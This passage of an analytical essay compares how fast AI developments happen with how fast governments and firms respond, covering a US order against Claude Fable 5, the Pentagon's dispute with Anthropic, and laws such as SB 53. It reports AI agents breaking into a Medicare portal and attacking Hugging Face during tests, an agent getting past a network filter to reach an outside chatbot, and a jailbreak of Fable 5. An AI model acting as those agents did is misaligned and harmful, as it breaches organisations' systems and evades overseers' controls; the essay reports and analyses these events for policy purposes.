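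The delays were similar in length but had different causes. Napier wrote his dispatch the day after the battle, and most of the delay was the journey. OpenAI had the records of the Medicare break-in from the start, and the delay lasted until somebody read them. A director who knew how fast the mail travelled could roughly predict when he would hear of a battle, but nobody can predict when a firm will find an incident it isn't looking for, and it may never find it.

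The forged agreement in Sind is therefore a closer comparison than the battle. Ships carried a false story to London in a couple of months, but the British took seven years to learn the truth, and then only because two of the men involved had quarrelled. Anthropic likewise learned of the April break-in because a rival's unrelated announcement gave it a reason to check.

AI firms have a great advantage in finding past incidents, since they can search their old records whenever they choose to pay for it. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models go through about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised processors. At that rate, a year's search would cost over $180 million. The East India Company's directors also had more paper than their clerks could read, but they could not have paid to have it all searched in a few months.

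### Incidents that nobody has found

The tables include only incidents that somebody discovered and made public, so they probably understate the delays. A break-in from April 2026 could have stayed hidden for nearly eight months and still have been found by late November, but one that takes a year to find would be missing. Incidents with the longest delays are counted last, so the average delay is likely to rise as firms work through their records.

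Known incidents are also biased towards those with alert victims or embarrassed rivals. OpenAI found the Medicare case, and Anthropic found all three of its own, in searches that followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's alarm of 19 July might have uncovered that attack even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. But if neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had caught it, the Medicare break-in could easily still be unknown. Serious incidents may come to light sooner because they do more damage, but an AI agent that quietly reads files may leave no damage to notice.

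OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its AI agents. Without the dates of those incidents and notices, nobody outside the company can say whether 83 days was unusual. OpenAI adopted a disclosure timetable in September, according to press reports that a ministerial aide quoted in one of the tabled emails. Under it, OpenAI would publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within twelve. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, thirteen days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

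Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had not found any cases involving Australian government websites. In July, OpenAI had not yet found any either.

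## Do AI systems change things faster than governments can respond?

Services Australia took its Medicare statistics portal offline on 15 September 2026, 88 days after OpenAI's AI agent broke into it. The break-in took about an hour. Dividing 88 days by one hour, the same calculation used for Clive and Napier, gives a ratio of about 2,100, compared with 2.4 for the conquest of Sind. The ratio is this large mostly because of the event chosen. Few changes that AI brings happen within an hour, and governments have sometimes responded much faster than Australia did.

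### Minutes, weeks and months

Individual actions by AI agents are the hardest for a government to respond to in time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests responsible eight days after the attack started. Even the firm running the agents took about four times as long to respond as the attack lasted. When things move this fast, the most useful order is one written beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move past a preset level so that nobody has to decide in a panic.

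A model release leaves officials more time. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of what models can do. According to Epoch AI, the lead on that index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. That figure only roughly approximates how long a release takes to become hard to undo, but it shows how long a government has to act on the leading model before another overtakes it.

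The general rise in capability is slower still and has no single date. In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task the best models could complete four times out of five was doubling about every 4.2 months. (Task length here means how long the work would take a skilled person.)

Laws take longer than any of this. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. California's SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in January 2025, was much quicker and took effect on 1 January 2026.

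| Change | Time allowed | Response | Response time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent enters the Medicare portal | 1 hour | Agency takes the portal offline | 88 days | 2,100 |
| AI agents attack Hugging Face | 2 days | OpenAI begins to shut down its tests | 8 days | 4 |
| New model takes the lead | 7 weeks | US order against Claude Fable 5 | 3 days | 0.06 |
| New model takes the lead | 7 weeks | SB 53 | 51 weeks | 7 |
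| New model takes the lead | 7 weeks | EU AI Act | 171 weeks | 24 |
| Task length doubles | 4.2 months | SB 53 | 12 months | 3 |
| Task length doubles | 4.2 months | EU AI Act | 39 months | 9 |

SB 53 arguably took longer than the table shows, because it followed an earlier bill that Wiener introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. Counting from the first bill doubles the ratio for a new model to about 14.

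But the table is also unfair to laws. A letter from London answered one event, while a statute covers models that nobody had built when legislators wrote it. The Commission's original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators added one during the negotiations. Once a law is in force, it works like the instructions the directors gave servants before they sailed, so the years spent passing it no longer delay anything. The remaining danger is that it goes out of date. SB 53's computing threshold, for instance, would miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

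### The order against Fable 5

At the end of February 2026, Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, wrote in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that "there is no comparison between the speed of innovation and the speed of governance." Froman was referring to rules and laws, but government orders can be very fast.

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. on Friday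 the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the written order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

Anthropic itself suspended the models, in response to an order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The order required a licence before any foreign national could use them, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, as Fortune (2026) also reports, so it suspended access for everyone.

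Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can use one to tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

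According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. The lack of review probably explains much of the speed, since checks take time, as the East India Company's chairmen told Lord Ellenborough in 1829.

The legal basis was shaky. One of the two provisions the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The department also had to treat answering a user's question as exporting technology. Harvard Law Review argues that this is a considerable stretch, because the user never receives the model itself and the department has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein finds the authority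 plausible on its face, but notes that the House of Representatives thought it necessary in January to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

The facts were also in dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the same code. Anthropic stood to gain from that finding, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom it had shown Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the research. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, disagreed. He said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that the government had acted only after Anthropic refused to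 fix the fault or withdraw the model.

Officials had therefore acted within a day on a report from another company, but took much longer to reconsider. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government restored Mythos to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a fragile truce.

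Congress took no part in Lutnick's action. On 18 June members of the House wrote to ask him about his authority, and their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published, relied on public accounts and conversations with experts to describe what he had done. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would now have to go through the administration first. If the official meant this seriously, the administration had set up something like a licensing system in a day, with no published criteria. According to CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in such episodes.

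### Three days to decide, seven months to leave

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year moved almost as fast. The defence department wanted fewer restrictions on the firm's models, so this was not a case of oversight, but it shows how quickly a government can act once it has decided. The two sides had reportedly been arguing for months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hendrix's *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) records that on Tuesday 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5.01 p.m. on Friday to allow unrestricted use. Anthropic refused on Thursday.

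On Friday President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) is timestamped 5.31 p.m. in Washington, half an hour after the deadline. Hegseth made the formal determination later, on 3 March, and the department notified the company on 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

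Removing Claude took far longer. Hegseth had allowed six months, until late August. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 11 September the department was still preparing to move its classified work to other models by October. The department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products on 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites people who said that the military had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran.

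Claude was part of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such tools "are not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove.

The same difficulty of withdrawing helped to keep Sind British, and with AI it seems to depend heavily on how long a model has been in use. Anthropic withdrew Fable three days after its release, and users could go back to the company's other models. The American government, however, had been using Claude since 2024. On this evidence, dependence takes months or years to build, so seven weeks is probably too strict a limit for a release. If dependence takes a year to build, SB 53's ratio for a new model falls from 7 to about 1.

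The Pentagon eventually left, whereas Britain kept Sind. One reason is that the Pentagon had other suppliers, having signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Britain had no such alternative in Sind, because Napier had destroyed its only government. A country that relied on a single foreign supplier would be closer to Britain's position, and might tolerate a lot before switching off a model that its hospitals or tax offices needed.

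The courts were too slow to give Anthropic a final answer before it was harmed. Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 27 August, after 171 days, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful under one statute. On 25 September, after 200 days, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under another statute, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

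The appeals court found that the department had skipped procedures legally required before an exclusion, but held that the error was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. By then, the department's own deadline for ending all work with Anthropic was five days away. The company has challenged the ruling, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports, but even a win would come after the Pentagon had moved its work elsewhere. A government that acts in three days can therefore also change things before a firm can stop it.

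### When the firms stopped themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some of their own work between July and September. OpenAI began shutting down the tests behind the Hugging Face attack within hours of its alarm on 19 July. On 18 August, 29 days after finding that its AI agents were responsible for the attack, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, though the pause may have started before the announcement. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

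OpenAI's next pause was quicker and broader. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, at most five days later, it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to AI agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, which would mean OpenAI took much longer to respond.

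OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Its November agreement with METR covered its largest run of reinforcement learning, so by then OpenAI had either resumed training or expected to.

The firms made these decisions themselves, and no government is known to have asked for any of them. The decisions also affected work that the Fable order did not cover. Lutnick cut off Anthropic's customers and some of its staff from two models but did not stop the company from training the next one.

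A firm can halt its own training more easily than a government can, but it cannot halt its rivals'. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that if one laboratory pauses while the rest carry on, it could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Investors add to the pressure to keep going. The paper cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. So a voluntary pause can deal with a fault in one firm's systems but does little to slow the general rise in capability.

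Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If a firm builds a new model every seven weeks and its safety team checks models one at a time, taking ten weeks for each, the team falls three weeks further behind with every model. The firm could hire a second team or build more slowly, but outsiders currently cannot tell whether it needs to do either. Publishing the two figures would not require firms to slow down, which makes the proposal easier to accept but also weaker.

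### Weights that anyone can copy

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within five hours of the letter because the model ran on computers that the company or its cloud partners controlled, and users never had its weights. If a developer publishes a model's weights, however, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer can delete the original file, and a government can forbid further downloads, but neither can recall the copies already made.

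Such a release therefore becomes irreversible once the first downloads finish, perhaps within a few hours. Even a government that acted as quickly as the Commerce Department did in June would be too late. British ministers could still decide, after the conquest of Sind, whether to keep the province or give it back, but a government cannot recall published weights. If it wants any control, it has to exercise it before release.

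Published weights also limit what an order against a hosted model can achieve. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced Fable's exploit code in Anthropic's tests. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes the weights of its main models. Switching off Fable did not stop people from getting that ability elsewhere, though it may have kept them from getting other abilities that only Fable had.

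Even after a hosted model is withdrawn, users keep the code it wrote and the vulnerabilities it found. While the model is available, a rival can also ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic says foreign laboratories have used this process, called distillation, against it. Three days gives a rival little time for distillation, but seven weeks might be enough.

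### Advance notice and slow adoption

These ratios count time from a model's release, but governments often know about it earlier. Anthropic had told the American government several times that Fable was coming, according to a source close to the company who spoke to Axios, and officials did not object. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had also helped test its safeguards in the weeks before launch. Officials in London had no such warning of Plassey. A month of access before the public release would give even a slow ministry time to object, provided it knows what to look for. Amazon's researchers raised the alarm two days after Fable's launch, so the testers either had not found the technique or had not thought it important.

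A government also does not need to respond to every release. Most new top-ranked models are only slightly better than the ones they replace. The top model on one index changed 17 times in 28 months, but only a handful of those changes may have called for a government decision.

Businesses are adopting AI much more slowly than laboratories release it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census data showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%. At that pace, a law that takes a year or two to pass could still be in time to address AI's effects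 on jobs or a country's growing reliance on one supplier.

It would not have helped Hugging Face or Services Australia, because AI agents can do damage during a firm's own tests, before any customer has adopted them.
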